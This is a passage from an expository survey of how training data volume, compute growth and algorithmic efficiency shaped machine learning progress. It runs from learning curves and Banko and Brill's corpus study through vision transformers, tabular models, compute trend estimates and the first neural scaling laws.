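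The supply of labelled data probably had the most influence on when each field switched to neural networks. Speech recognition had hundreds of hours of transcribed recordings, and translation had millions of sentence pairs produced for other purposes. Both switched years before the rest of language processing, and without needing pretraining. Tagging, parsing and named entity recognition depended on texts that trained annotators had marked up by hand, and neural networks won decisively on these tasks only after they could learn from unlabelled text. No experiment isolates the effect of labelled data, but the results of Collobert and colleagues fit this explanation well. Their network trailed the benchmark system on named entities by almost 8 points without unlabelled text and by 0.6 with it.

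## How more data affects designed and learned features

The network of Collobert and colleagues did clearly worse than designed features when trained on little text, and almost as well when trained on a lot. A *learning curve* shows this kind of change by plotting a method's performance on test data against the number of training examples. The learning curves of two methods can cross, so the method that does better at one training set size may do worse at another.

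### Why learning curves cross

Suppose a classifier has trained on n examples and now makes mistakes at a rate R(n). Let R* be the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve from the raw input, and let R_F be the lowest rate that this classifier could achieve with the best possible setting of its parameters. Then

R(n) = R* + (R_F − R*) + (R(n) − R_F)

R* is above zero if the input doesn't determine the answer, as with a photograph too blurred for anyone to identify. The second term is the *approximation error*, which comes from what the model cannot represent. The best linear classifier on the raw XOR inputs gets three of the four cases right, so its approximation error is 25% if the cases are equally common, and more examples will not reduce it. The third term is the *estimation error*, which comes from having too few examples to find the best setting, and it shrinks as n grows.

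Designed features usually lead to a large approximation error and a small estimation error. If a descriptor gives the same numbers for a leopard and a jaguar, no classifier that relies on it can tell them apart. But the classifier has few parameters, so it needs few examples to set them. A network that learns its features can represent many more rules, and therefore needs more examples to choose among them.

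In many cases, statistical learning theory limits the estimation error to a constant divided by √n, with a larger constant for more flexible models. In this invented example, the designed features have an error of 0.10 + 2/√n and the learned features 0.02 + 10/√n:

| Training examples | Designed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.3% | 33.6% |
| 10,000 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 100,000 | 10.6% | 5.2% |
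| 1,000,000 | 10.2% | 3.0% |

If an engineer finds better features and lowers the error floor for designed features from 10% to 6%, the curves cross at 40,000 examples instead of 10,000. Researchers whose standard training sets have a few thousand examples could therefore see designed features win year after year and reasonably conclude that they are the better method.

Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles measured a real crossing in 2017. They trained a phrase-based system and a neural system to translate English into Spanish, using between 0.4 million and 386 million words of paired text. These are some of the BLEU scores:

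| Words of paired text | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 386 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

With the full data and a large language model built from extra Spanish text, the phrase-based system reached 30.4, so part of the neural system's lead depended on what data the phrase-based system could use. The amount of data a neural system needs to overtake a phrase-based one also depends on how well people train the network. In 2019 Rico Sennrich and Biao Zhang showed that a neural system tuned for small datasets could beat a phrase-based one with far less text than Koehn and Knowles had found necessary.

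### A billion words for choosing between "then" and "than"

The best-known early study of learning curves in language processing, Banko and Brill's *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), compared methods that all used designed features. Banko and Brill wanted to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft. Before inventing new features or algorithms, they tested how existing methods performed when trained on much more text.

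Banko and Brill (2001) compared methods for choosing the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "weather" and "whether". This task needs no hand labeling, because the word used in well-edited text is nearly always the correct answer. They collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. They trained each method on the first million words, the first five million and so on, then tested it on a separate million words from the *Wall Street Journal* and averaged the accuracy over ten sets of words.

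Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, by roughly equal amounts for each tenfold increase in text. The study's companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, shows that a smaller experiment could easily have hidden this. Banko and Brill first plotted one method's accuracy up to a million words on a linear horizontal axis, and it seemed to be levelling off. When they extended the plot to a billion words on a logarithmic axis, no method was close to its limit at a million.

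The ranking of the learners also changed as the training data grew. One learner stored which word had most often appeared between a given pair of neighbours. It was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Even so, with 10 million words it beat every other method trained on one million. Researchers at the time routinely published small differences between methods trained on a million words or less, and Banko and Brill saw no reason to expect such rankings to hold with more data.

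In a sample of the mistakes that one method, winnow, still made after training on a billion words, 57% were estimation errors, where a helpful nearby word had never occurred in training. More text could fix these. Another 42% were approximation errors, where the designed features did not contain enough information to choose the right word. In "It's like you're king of the hill", for example, the words next to "you're" would suit "your" just as well. The remaining 1% were mistakes in the newspaper text.

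Two ways of raising accuracy without more labelled data worked less well than adding it. Banko and Brill found that letting several methods vote helped with small training sets, but gained little beyond a million words and reduced accuracy on the largest sets. They also trained ten classifiers on a million labelled words, ran them on the remaining text, and added the cases on which all ten agreed to the training data. For "then" and "than", this raised accuracy from 96.2% to 97.2% after 100 million words had been processed, but accuracy fell to 95.9% after 500 million. With a billion correctly labelled words, it was 98.8%.

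Most tasks have no free labels. Banko and Brill estimated that checking part-of-speech tags for a billion words by hand would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million at $10 an hour. They thought better tools might reduce this to $200,000. Researchers mostly trained models on unlabeled text instead.

### Counting at the scale of the web

N-gram models need no labels, so they could be trained on very large amounts of text. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues trained n-gram models for Google's translation system on up to 2 trillion tokens, and the largest model held 300 billion n-grams. Kneser-Ney smoothing is awkward at this size, so they introduced a crude substitute called Stupid Backoff. If a five-word sequence occurs in the training text, its score is its count divided by the count of its first four words. If it does not, the program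 drops the first word, tries again and multiplies the result by 0.4. The scores are not probabilities, because they don't add up to 1. But as the training text grew, the method came close to Kneser-Ney in quality. Careful smoothing matters most for sequences that are missing from the training text, and more text leaves fewer of them.

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, concluded from such results that a simple model trained on a great deal of text beats a more sophisticated one trained on less. They pointed to a collection of n-gram counts that Google had released in 2006, based on a trillion words of unfiltered web text. The text was full of spelling mistakes, but they thought its size, a million times that of the hand-corrected Brown corpus, outweighed its faults. They also described a program that fills holes in photographs by copying from other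 photographs. It worked poorly with thousands of photographs and well with millions.

Halevy and colleagues advised learning from unlabelled data, because there is so much more of it, and using models that grow with the data. The success of later language models supports this advice. But they also advised against "inventing new concepts with clusters of words", because language already has words for the important concepts and abstract representations tend to lose information. Word vectors, whose individual numbers have no names in any language, and pretrained transformers succeeded by doing roughly what this advice warned against.

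N-gram models cannot apply what they learn about one word to similar words, so their gains from more text became small. *Statistical Machine Translation with Local Language Models* (Monz, 2011) reports that Brants and colleagues gained about 0.5 BLEU points for each doubling of news text and 0.15 for each doubling of general web text. At the web-text rate, a thousand times more text, or about ten doublings, would add about 1.5 points. In one remaining error that Monz describes, a system translating from Arabic produced "press statements of controversial" because the news text used to train its language model did not contain "controversial press statements".

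*Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (2015) extrapolated the learning curve of a five-word n-gram model and estimated that, beyond a trillion words, each tenfold increase in text would reduce perplexity by less than 6%. Memory was a problem much earlier, as the model trained on 8 billion words took up 362 gigabytes in a standard format and 69 in a compressed one. An n-gram model's improvement levels off because it learns about each sequence separately, and most long sequences are rare at any scale. The cause is not a fixed number of parameters, since the model grows with its training text.

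### Ten times PASCAL

In vision, *Do We Need More Training Data?* (Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the leading object detectors of around 2012 would keep improving with more images. The researchers collected 50,772 images for 11 PASCAL categories that together had 4,609 in the 2010 edition. They sampled pictures from Flickr the way the PASCAL organisers had and paid Mechanical Turk workers to draw the boxes. As a check, they showed someone pairs of horse boxes, one from each collection, and asked which was better. The answers split 49 to 51.

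Their basic model was a mixture of templates on HOG features. Each template is a linear classifier for one appearance of the object, such as a bus seen from the front, and an image region's score is the highest score any template gives it. They varied the number of templates and the number of training images.

At first, more data sometimes made the detectors worse. One cause was a setting that controls how closely the classifier fits individual examples. Standard software kept it constant, although its best value changes with the number of examples. Hard examples were another cause. A single template trained on faces from all angles made 900 mistakes on the training images, while one trained only on the frontal faces made 470 on the same images. The support vector machine's penalty grows without limit as a mistake gets larger, so a few profiles that the template could never match made it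 worse at matching the other faces.

After fixing these problems, they found that performance levelled off at about ten templates with about 100 examples each. The curves still rose on a logarithmic axis, as in Banko and Brill's experiment, but slowly. By extending the steepest curve, for motorbikes, they estimated that an average precision of 95% would require 10¹² example motorbikes. That figure is only an illustration, since no one knows whether HOG features could reach 95% at all.

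It would be natural to blame the features, but Zhu and colleagues found that other models did better on the same ones. A deformable part model is mathematically equivalent to a mixture of about 10²⁰ rigid templates, one for each arrangement of the parts, all built from the same few part filters. It can therefore recognise an arrangement that never occurred in training. These are the results for face detection:

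| Model on HOG features | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Mixture of rigid templates, 900 training faces | 76% |
| Part model that finds its own parts | 79% |
| Templates that share parts marked by people, only in arrangements seen in training | 85% |
| Part model with parts marked by people, any arrangement | 91% |

The last model needed fewer than 200 faces, while the rigid templates would, by extrapolation, have needed 10¹⁰ to match it. The comparison is slightly uneven because the last two models also had the eyes, nose and other landmarks marked by people. For buses, without such marks, the part model scored 63% and the rigid templates 56%. So much of the approximation error came from the classifier on top of the features.

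Zhu and colleagues concluded that better models would bring larger gains than more data, and that the field did not have to wait for better features. The first conclusion held up well. The second looks weaker beside R-CNN, whose learned features raised the score on PASCAL by 20 points over a part model with HOG. In *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models*, Modolo, Vezhnevets and Ferrari (2015) trained part models on up to 25,774 cars. With the usual four components, tripling the data to the full set added only 1%. Using 16 components helped, but with 30 the model overfitted and did worse than with four. A detector that kept a separate template for every training example was still improving on the full set, but it reached only 53% on cars, against 69% for the part model, and took ten minutes per image.

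### 300 million images

Google Research's *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* pointed out in 2017 that graphics processors had become more powerful and convolutional networks larger over the previous five years, while the largest standard training set had stayed the same size. For the paper, Chen Sun and colleagues at Google and Carnegie Mellon University therefore trained a 101-layer ResNet on JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images in about 18,000 categories. Software had assigned the labels using signals from the web, and about a fifth of them were wrong. Training took two months on 50 GPUs.

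"Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era" (2017) reports results from fine-tuning a network pretrained on 300 million images. Average precision on PASCAL VOC 2007 was 81.4%, compared with 76.3% after pretraining on ImageNet. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.5% to 79.2%. When the training was repeated with 10, 30 and 100 million images, detection performance grew with the logarithm of the number of images, with no sign of levelling off at 300 million.

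These networks improved logarithmically with more data, and the curves for HOG templates had a similar shape. A clearer difference is that larger networks made more use of the data, whereas part models with more components soon overfitted. On COCO, another detection benchmark, the extra images added 1.9 points to a ResNet with 50 layers and 3 points to one with 152. The wrong labels did less harm than Banko and Brill's attempt at automatic labelling might suggest, perhaps because their program learned from its own guesses and so reinforced its mistakes.

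Convolutional networks learn their features, but the convolution itself is a design decision. The *vision transformer*, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google presented in 2020, drops most of it. It cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector with one learned linear formula, and passes the vectors to a transformer as if they were words. Nothing in the design tells the network that neighbouring patches belong together, so it has to learn this from the images. These are the ImageNet accuracies of two versions after pretraining on three collections:

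| Pretraining images | Base version (86 million parameters) | Large version (307 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| 14 million (full ImageNet) | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 300 million (JFT) | 84.2% | 87.1% |

When trained on 1.3 million images, the large transformer did worse than the smaller one, and both did worse than comparable ResNets. To find how much data transformers needed to overtake ResNets, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained both on random subsets of JFT. The transformers were much worse with 9 million images and better with 90 million or more. With all of JFT, the largest transformer reached 88.6% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for the best ResNet, and took about a quarter of the computation to train.

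As in translation, better training moved the crossing point. Within months, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained the base version on ImageNet alone and reached 81.8%, mainly by altering the training images much more heavily. These alterations supply some of the missing knowledge in another form, because people decide which changes leave the label the same.

### Tabular data

Designed features remained in use longest for tables, such as a hospital's records with one row per patient and columns for age, blood pressure and diagnosis. Each column is already a feature that a person chose to measure, and analysts often add more, such as the ratio of debt to income. The usual method is *gradient-boosted trees*. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether age is above 60, and outputs a number. Boosting sums many small trees, training each new one to correct the errors of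 the sum so far.

In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared tree-based methods with neural networks on 45 tabular datasets, using at most 10,000 training rows in the main experiment. They tried the same number of hyperparameter settings for each method, and the tree-based methods performed better at every number they tested. The gap was smaller with 50,000 rows.

They also altered the tables to find out why. When they smoothed the training labels, so that similar rows had similar answers, the trees got worse and the networks hardly changed, which suggests that networks are bad at fitting the abrupt jumps in real tables. Removing the least informative columns narrowed the gap, and adding columns of random numbers widened it. Finally, they replaced the columns with random mixtures of all the columns (a rotation), and the trees fell behind the networks. A column like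 age means something by itself, and trees examine one column at a time, while a standard network treats age and an arbitrary mixture of age and blood pressure alike. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that, in the worst case, a learner that treats columns and mixtures alike needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Its estimation error can therefore be large when there are few examples, as in most tables.

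Pretraining reduced this disadvantage, as it had for text. TabPFN, from Frank Hutter's group in Freiburg, is a transformer trained on many millions of artificial tables. For a new table, it takes the labelled and unlabelled rows together as input and predicts the missing labels without further training. The version published in *Nature* in January 2025 handled up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On classification tasks, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning.

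Results were more mixed on TabArena, a benchmark that Nick Erickson and colleagues introduced later in 2025. Pretrained networks did best on the smaller tables, boosted trees remained strong, and ordinary neural networks had caught up with the trees when given enough time for tuning and averaging several models. In November 2025 TabPFN-2.5, with Grinsztajn as first author, raised the limits to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. Early in 2026 a group that included Varoquaux released TabICLv2, which, without tuning, ranked above a tuned version of TabPFN-2.5 on TabArena. Two of the three researchers who had explained the trees' lead in 2022 thus later helped end it on small and medium-sized tables. Their networks still start from columns that people chose and learn only how to combine them.

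## Training compute and its share in progress

The large datasets of the 2010s helped only people who had enough compute to train on them. Google's training run on 300 million images used 50 GPUs for two months. Training compute grew about a billionfold between AlexNet in 2012 and the largest known run of 2025. The rate of growth is fairly easy to estimate, but it is much harder to work out how much of the progress in AI this growth explains.

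### Estimating the compute of one run

Developers seldom publish the number of operations in a training run, so others have to estimate it. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez used two methods to do this in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), and AlexNet's creators had published enough detail to apply both.

The more direct method counts operations. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition, to process one image. That is 1.5 billion FLOP, and the backward pass triples it. Krizhevsky's team went through 1.2 million images about 90 times:

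0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The other method starts from the hardware. The team used two GPUs for about 5.5 days, or 475,200 seconds. Each GPU could do at most 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second, and Amodei and Hernandez assumed that programs typically reach a third of the maximum:

2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 475,200 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The shortcut C ≈ 6ND, with images in place of tokens, would give only 3.9 × 10¹⁶, because convolutional layers reuse their weights.

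The two methods don't always agree this closely. For a Google project that trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design, the estimates were 1.9 × 10²¹ and 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Some estimates also required a guess. Google had published the training time of a research version of its 2016 translation system, but the production version was trained on 100 to 1,000 times more text and went through it once instead of ten times. It therefore took between 10 and 100 times more compute, so Amodei and Hernandez multiplied the research version's compute by 32, the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale.

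The training compute estimates were meant to be accurate within a factor of two or three. An error of that size would spoil a comparison between two similar models, but it hardly matters for a trend that covers many factors of ten. A more serious problem is that such estimates usually cover only the final training run, which leaves out the year Krizhevsky spent adjusting and retraining AlexNet.

### How fast compute grew

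Amodei and Hernandez plotted 15 systems, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months and grown 300,000-fold. At the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, it would have grown sevenfold. A later addendum extended the data back to 1959 and showed that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012.

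In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. They identified a period of slow growth in training compute before 2010, a period of fast growth after it, and a separate trend of very large models that began with AlphaGo in late 2015.

For the years that Amodei and Hernandez studied, the bigger dataset gives almost the same doubling time, 3.7 months. But GPT-3, which appeared in May 2020, two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero, used only about 1.5 times as much compute. At the rate estimated in 2018, the largest run by then would have used more than 500 times as much. Sevilla and colleagues think that a few projects with unusually large training runs entered the data partway through and made a single line through all the points too steep. They picked out these projects by eye, found a statistical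 threshold that reproduced their choice, and admitted that they were not confident in the distinction. One could equally describe the data as a single trend that slowed after 2017.

Sevilla went on to direct Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends. In 2024 it repeated the analysis with three times as much data. Among models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they came out, growth slowed to 4.2-fold a year after 2018. The figure is 3.3-fold with AlphaGo Zero and another version of AlphaGo included, but those two used most of their compute to simulate games. Training compute for language models grew faster, at 9.5-fold a year from 2017, but it started low, and its growth slowed to about fivefold a year once they caught up with the largest models of other kinds in 2020.

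More recent figures are similar. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put growth in training compute for notable models at 4.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold a year for the leading language models.

| Published | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
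| 2022 | Milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| 2022 | Milestone systems, without the very large ones | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| 2022 | Very large systems only | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| 2024 | Top ten at release, without the two AlphaGo versions | 2018–2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2× |
| 2025 | Notable models | Since 2010 | 5.6 months | 4.4× |
| 2026 | Leading language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

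Epoch AI estimates that training took 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Its largest estimate is about 5 × 10²⁶, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. Companies have become more secretive, so larger runs may exist.

### Why the 2018 rate did not last

Amodei and Hernandez expected cost to limit the trend eventually. But the largest runs of 2018 used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so they thought it a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, in another report called *AI and Compute*, concluded that that rate of growth was unsustainable because of cost, chip supply and engineering difficulty.

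Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that the field began with a *compute overhang*, meaning that experiments before 2018 were small compared with what existing hardware allowed. Researchers who saw that larger networks worked better could use more of that hardware. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large clusters built for the purpose, which took longer. On this account, the 3.4-month doubling was a one-time period of catching up, as the field moved from two gaming cards to large clusters.

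Sevilla and colleagues listed other possible causes, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, limited budgets, and large models that companies never disclosed. No one has separated their effects.

### What made the extra compute usable

Few machine learning researchers used GPUs before 2012. Most large results used 1 to 8 GPUs between 2012 and 2014, and 10 to 100 between 2014 and 2016.

The usual way to train on more chips is *data parallelism*. Each chip holds a copy of the network and calculates the slopes of the loss for its own share of a batch of examples. The chips then average their slopes and all make the same update. The average is an estimate of the slopes over the whole training set. Using four times as many examples halves the random error in this estimate, and once the error is small, adding chips brings little benefit. Around 2016, researchers found ways to train with much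 larger batches, which let at least some applications benefit from more chips.

A network that does not fit in one chip's memory has to be split across several, as Krizhevsky did with AlexNet's filters. The chips then have to exchange intermediate results throughout training, so the speed of the connections between them matters as well as their own speed. According to Sevilla and colleagues, splitting a network efficiently often takes a dedicated engineering team.

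Epoch AI has divided the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. Each year, the leading training runs used about 1.69 times as many chips, lasted 1.53 times as long, and ran on chips 1.41 times as fast. Multiplied together, these factors give annual growth of 3.6 times. This is slightly below the 4.2 times measured directly because not every developer reports all three numbers.

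Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with the price of the chips spread over their useful life. Epoch AI now puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has also bought about 49% more computing power each year. Together, these rates imply growth of about 5.2-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49), which matches the fivefold growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, though the bill also covers running models for customers.

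### Reaching AlexNet's accuracy with less compute

Training methods have also improved as compute has grown. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures this improvement by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance as an older one.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later image networks needed to match AlexNet. They trained each network, mostly from public code, until it matched the 20.9% top-5 error of their copy of AlexNet. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, equivalent to halving the requirement every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the same training 11 times cheaper from 2012 to 2019.

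The saving came partly from fewer passes through the images and partly from less arithmetic per pass. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but 2.6 times as much arithmetic per pass. EfficientNet (2019) needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half the arithmetic per pass.

The exact factor depends on training choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have made the gain 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the step size shrinks during training, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four.

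Even so, they suspected that 44 was too low as a measure of progress, because it counts efficiency gains only after someone first reaches a given level of performance. The Fisher vector systems of 2012 might not have matched AlexNet with any amount of compute, and the figure leaves out that advance. They also multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute by the 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018, and estimated that the largest experiments had 7.5 million times more "effective compute" than in 2012. They called this part of their work speculative.

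### Dividing the credit in language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues could not retrain ten years of models for *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), so they fitted a scaling law to the published results of 231 models on Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank from 2012 to 2023. The law treats each parameter and each training token as worth a constant percentage more every year.

Because C ≈ 6ND, gains per parameter and per token multiply. If better methods doubled the worth of a parameter every 12 months and the worth of a token every 24, they would double the worth of compute every 1/(1/12 + 1/24) = 8 months. The actual estimate of this doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3.

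If this rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods were worth as much as 22,000 times more compute. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, which accounts for a little under two thirds of the total doublings.

Ho and colleagues also divided up the improvement in perplexity, which is less straightforward because the effect of compute depends on the methods already in use, and vice versa. Suppose perplexity starts at 100. More compute alone lowers it to 50, better methods alone lower it to 80, and both together lower it to 45. Compute then lowers perplexity by 50 points if it is added first and 35 if it is added second, while methods lower it by 20 or 5. The *Shapley value* averages each factor's contribution over the possible orders, which gives 42.5 points to compute and 12.5 to methods, or 77% and 23%. On real data, Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95% of the gains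 to scale and 5 to 40% to methods.

These ranges are wide partly because researchers tended to introduce new methods and larger models at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The fit also cannot distinguish a better method from cleaner training text. Nobody has matched an old model's performance using 22,000 times less compute. Ho and colleagues warned that some methods may help only at large scale, in which case a single rate of progress would be misleading.

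Later experiments support the warning. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the methods it tested reduce training compute only about 7.9-fold compared with an older recurrent network at the performance a transformer reaches with 10¹⁵ FLOP. The saving is far larger at 2023 scale, and the switch from recurrent networks to transformers accounts for 72% of it, measured logarithmically. Most of the rest comes from dividing compute better between parameters and tokens. Ho and colleagues had put the transformer's share at about 20%, using a formula that gave it nearly the same advantage at every scale.

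A small difference in slope is enough to cause this. Suppose two methods start at the same loss, which then falls as C⁻⁰·⁰⁵ for the old method and C⁻⁰·⁰⁶ for the new one, where C is compute as a multiple of the starting amount. The old method needs C¹·² to match what the new one does with C, so the new method reduces the compute needed by a factor of C⁰·². That factor is 10 when C is 10⁵ and 100 when C is 10¹⁰. Any statement that methods improved by some factor is therefore incomplete without the scale at which it was measured.

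### Data or models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two things that Ho and colleagues could not. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and a public collection of text from the same year. The earliest collection had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to. The latest drew on scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to predict which text improves a model. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

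Patel and Han compared the models' scores on ten benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured models trained on similar text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a doubling every 13 months. This is slower than Ho and colleagues' estimate but within their confidence interval.

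The experiment was small, with its largest runs using about 20 times as much compute as AlexNet and 50 million times less than Grok 4. The benchmarks were fairly easy, and the scores were noisy, so Patel and Han repeated runs with different random starting points. They expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Strict filtering can even hurt large models by leaving so little text that they must train on it dozens of times.

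Patel and Han also argue that compute savings understate the value of work on models. In their view, this work mainly helped by making larger runs possible, because it kept training stable and got around limits on memory and on the connections between chips. Their small runs would hardly show this benefit, which also makes the percentages of Ho and colleagues harder to interpret. If a new design lets researchers use a hundred times more chips, a statistical fit will attribute the resulting gain to compute, even though nobody could have used that much compute without the design.

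### The price of a fixed score

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. This measure is easy to confuse with algorithmic efficiency, but it is different. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question.

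This is the cost of using a model, while the studies above measured the compute needed to train one. The two can move in opposite directions. Developers often train a fairly small model on far more text than would minimise training compute, up to 100 times more by Patel and Han's account, because a small model is cheaper to run.

Besides methods, prices depend on hardware and competition. Computing power per dollar grows by 49% a year, which accounts for a factor of only about 1.5 in the 13-fold fall. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score falls by 66% a quarter when the score is first reached and by 32% a quarter two years later, perhaps because a company can charge extra while it is the only one offering that level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year and attributes it to a combination of economic forces, hardware and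 algorithms. Earlier estimates it cites range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

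## The first scaling laws for neural networks

Developers were willing to multiply their spending on training partly because they could estimate in advance what a larger run would achieve. The method they used predates large networks and was proposed in 1993 by Cortes, Jackel and colleagues in *Learning Curves*, which predicted a classifier's error after training on a full dataset from a few small runs on parts of it.

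### Forecasting an error rate from small runs

Cortes and colleagues worked at Bell Laboratories, where training a new digit recogniser on all 60,000 images took three weeks. They assumed that the error on test examples falls towards a limit a as the number n of training examples grows. The error on the training examples themselves rises towards the same limit, because a small set is easier to fit:

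test error = a + b·n⁻ᵅ

training error = a − b·n⁻ᵅ

The test and training errors add up to 2a, and their difference, 2b·n⁻ᵅ, is a straight line when plotted against n on logarithmic axes. Suppose a classifier has a test error of 4% and a training error of 2% after 10,000 examples, and 3.5% and 2.5% after 40,000. The sum is 6% both times, so a is 3%. The difference halved when the number of examples quadrupled, so α is 0.5. With 160,000 examples, the difference should be 0.5% and the test error 3.25%.

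"Learning Curves: Asymptotic Values and Rate of Convergence" (Cortes et al., 1993) tested its method for forecasting error on a version of LeNet with extra feature maps. Three small training runs predicted that the network's error on the full training set would be less than half that of the older LeNet. The full run took three weeks, and the measured error was close to the forecast. The paper also found that the exponent describing how fast error falls with more data was smaller for harder tasks, which the theory of the time did not explain.

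In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu used about 50 years of GPU time to study translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they trained networks on 0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, and searched for the network size that did best at each step. The points on the resulting curve of error against data therefore come from networks of increasing size.

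In translation, a network with a fixed size of 17 million parameters improved with an exponent of 0.36, then levelled off as it ran out of capacity. The curve through the best networks had a smaller exponent, 0.128, but stayed straight for longer.

| Task | Measure | Exponent | Fall with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 26% |
| Predicting words | Loss | 0.066 | 14% |
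| Predicting characters | Loss | 0.094 | 19% |
| Image classification | Top-1 error | 0.309 | 51% |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 50% |

Most theoretical work had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. Real networks learned far more slowly than that, and language models were the slowest.

Hestness and colleagues divided the learning curve into three regions. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing. On ImageNet, this region lasted until about 25 images per category. In the middle region, the error follows a power law. In the last region, the error approaches an irreducible level, caused for instance by wrong labels. They reached this last region only on toy problems.

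They also reported that better designs lower the curve without making it steeper. Two quite different recurrent networks had almost the same exponent for predicting words, and changing the training procedure for character models lowered the error by about 5% at every size. Later evidence suggests that this pattern doesn't hold for all designs. The 2025 experiments on algorithmic progress found that the transformer's advantage over an older recurrent network grows with compute, so researchers can't rely on comparing designs on small datasets and scaling up the best one. The two networks that Hestness's group compared were probably still too similar to show this.

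When a large model fell short of the power law's straight line, the group took this as a sign of poor settings and searched for better ones, which usually closed much of the gap. That is sensible engineering, but it means the results fit a power law partly because the group tuned its models toward one.

### Adding model size to the formula

A developer with a fixed budget needs to know how error depends on model size as well as data. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, fitted one formula for both, with n training examples and m parameters:

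error ≈ a·n⁻ᵅ + b·m⁻ᵝ + c

Each term is a separate source of error. If the three terms are 10%, 2% and 5%, an infinitely large model would remove only 2 of the 17 points, so the money is better spent on data. A further adjustment makes the error approach that of random guessing when the data or the model is tiny.

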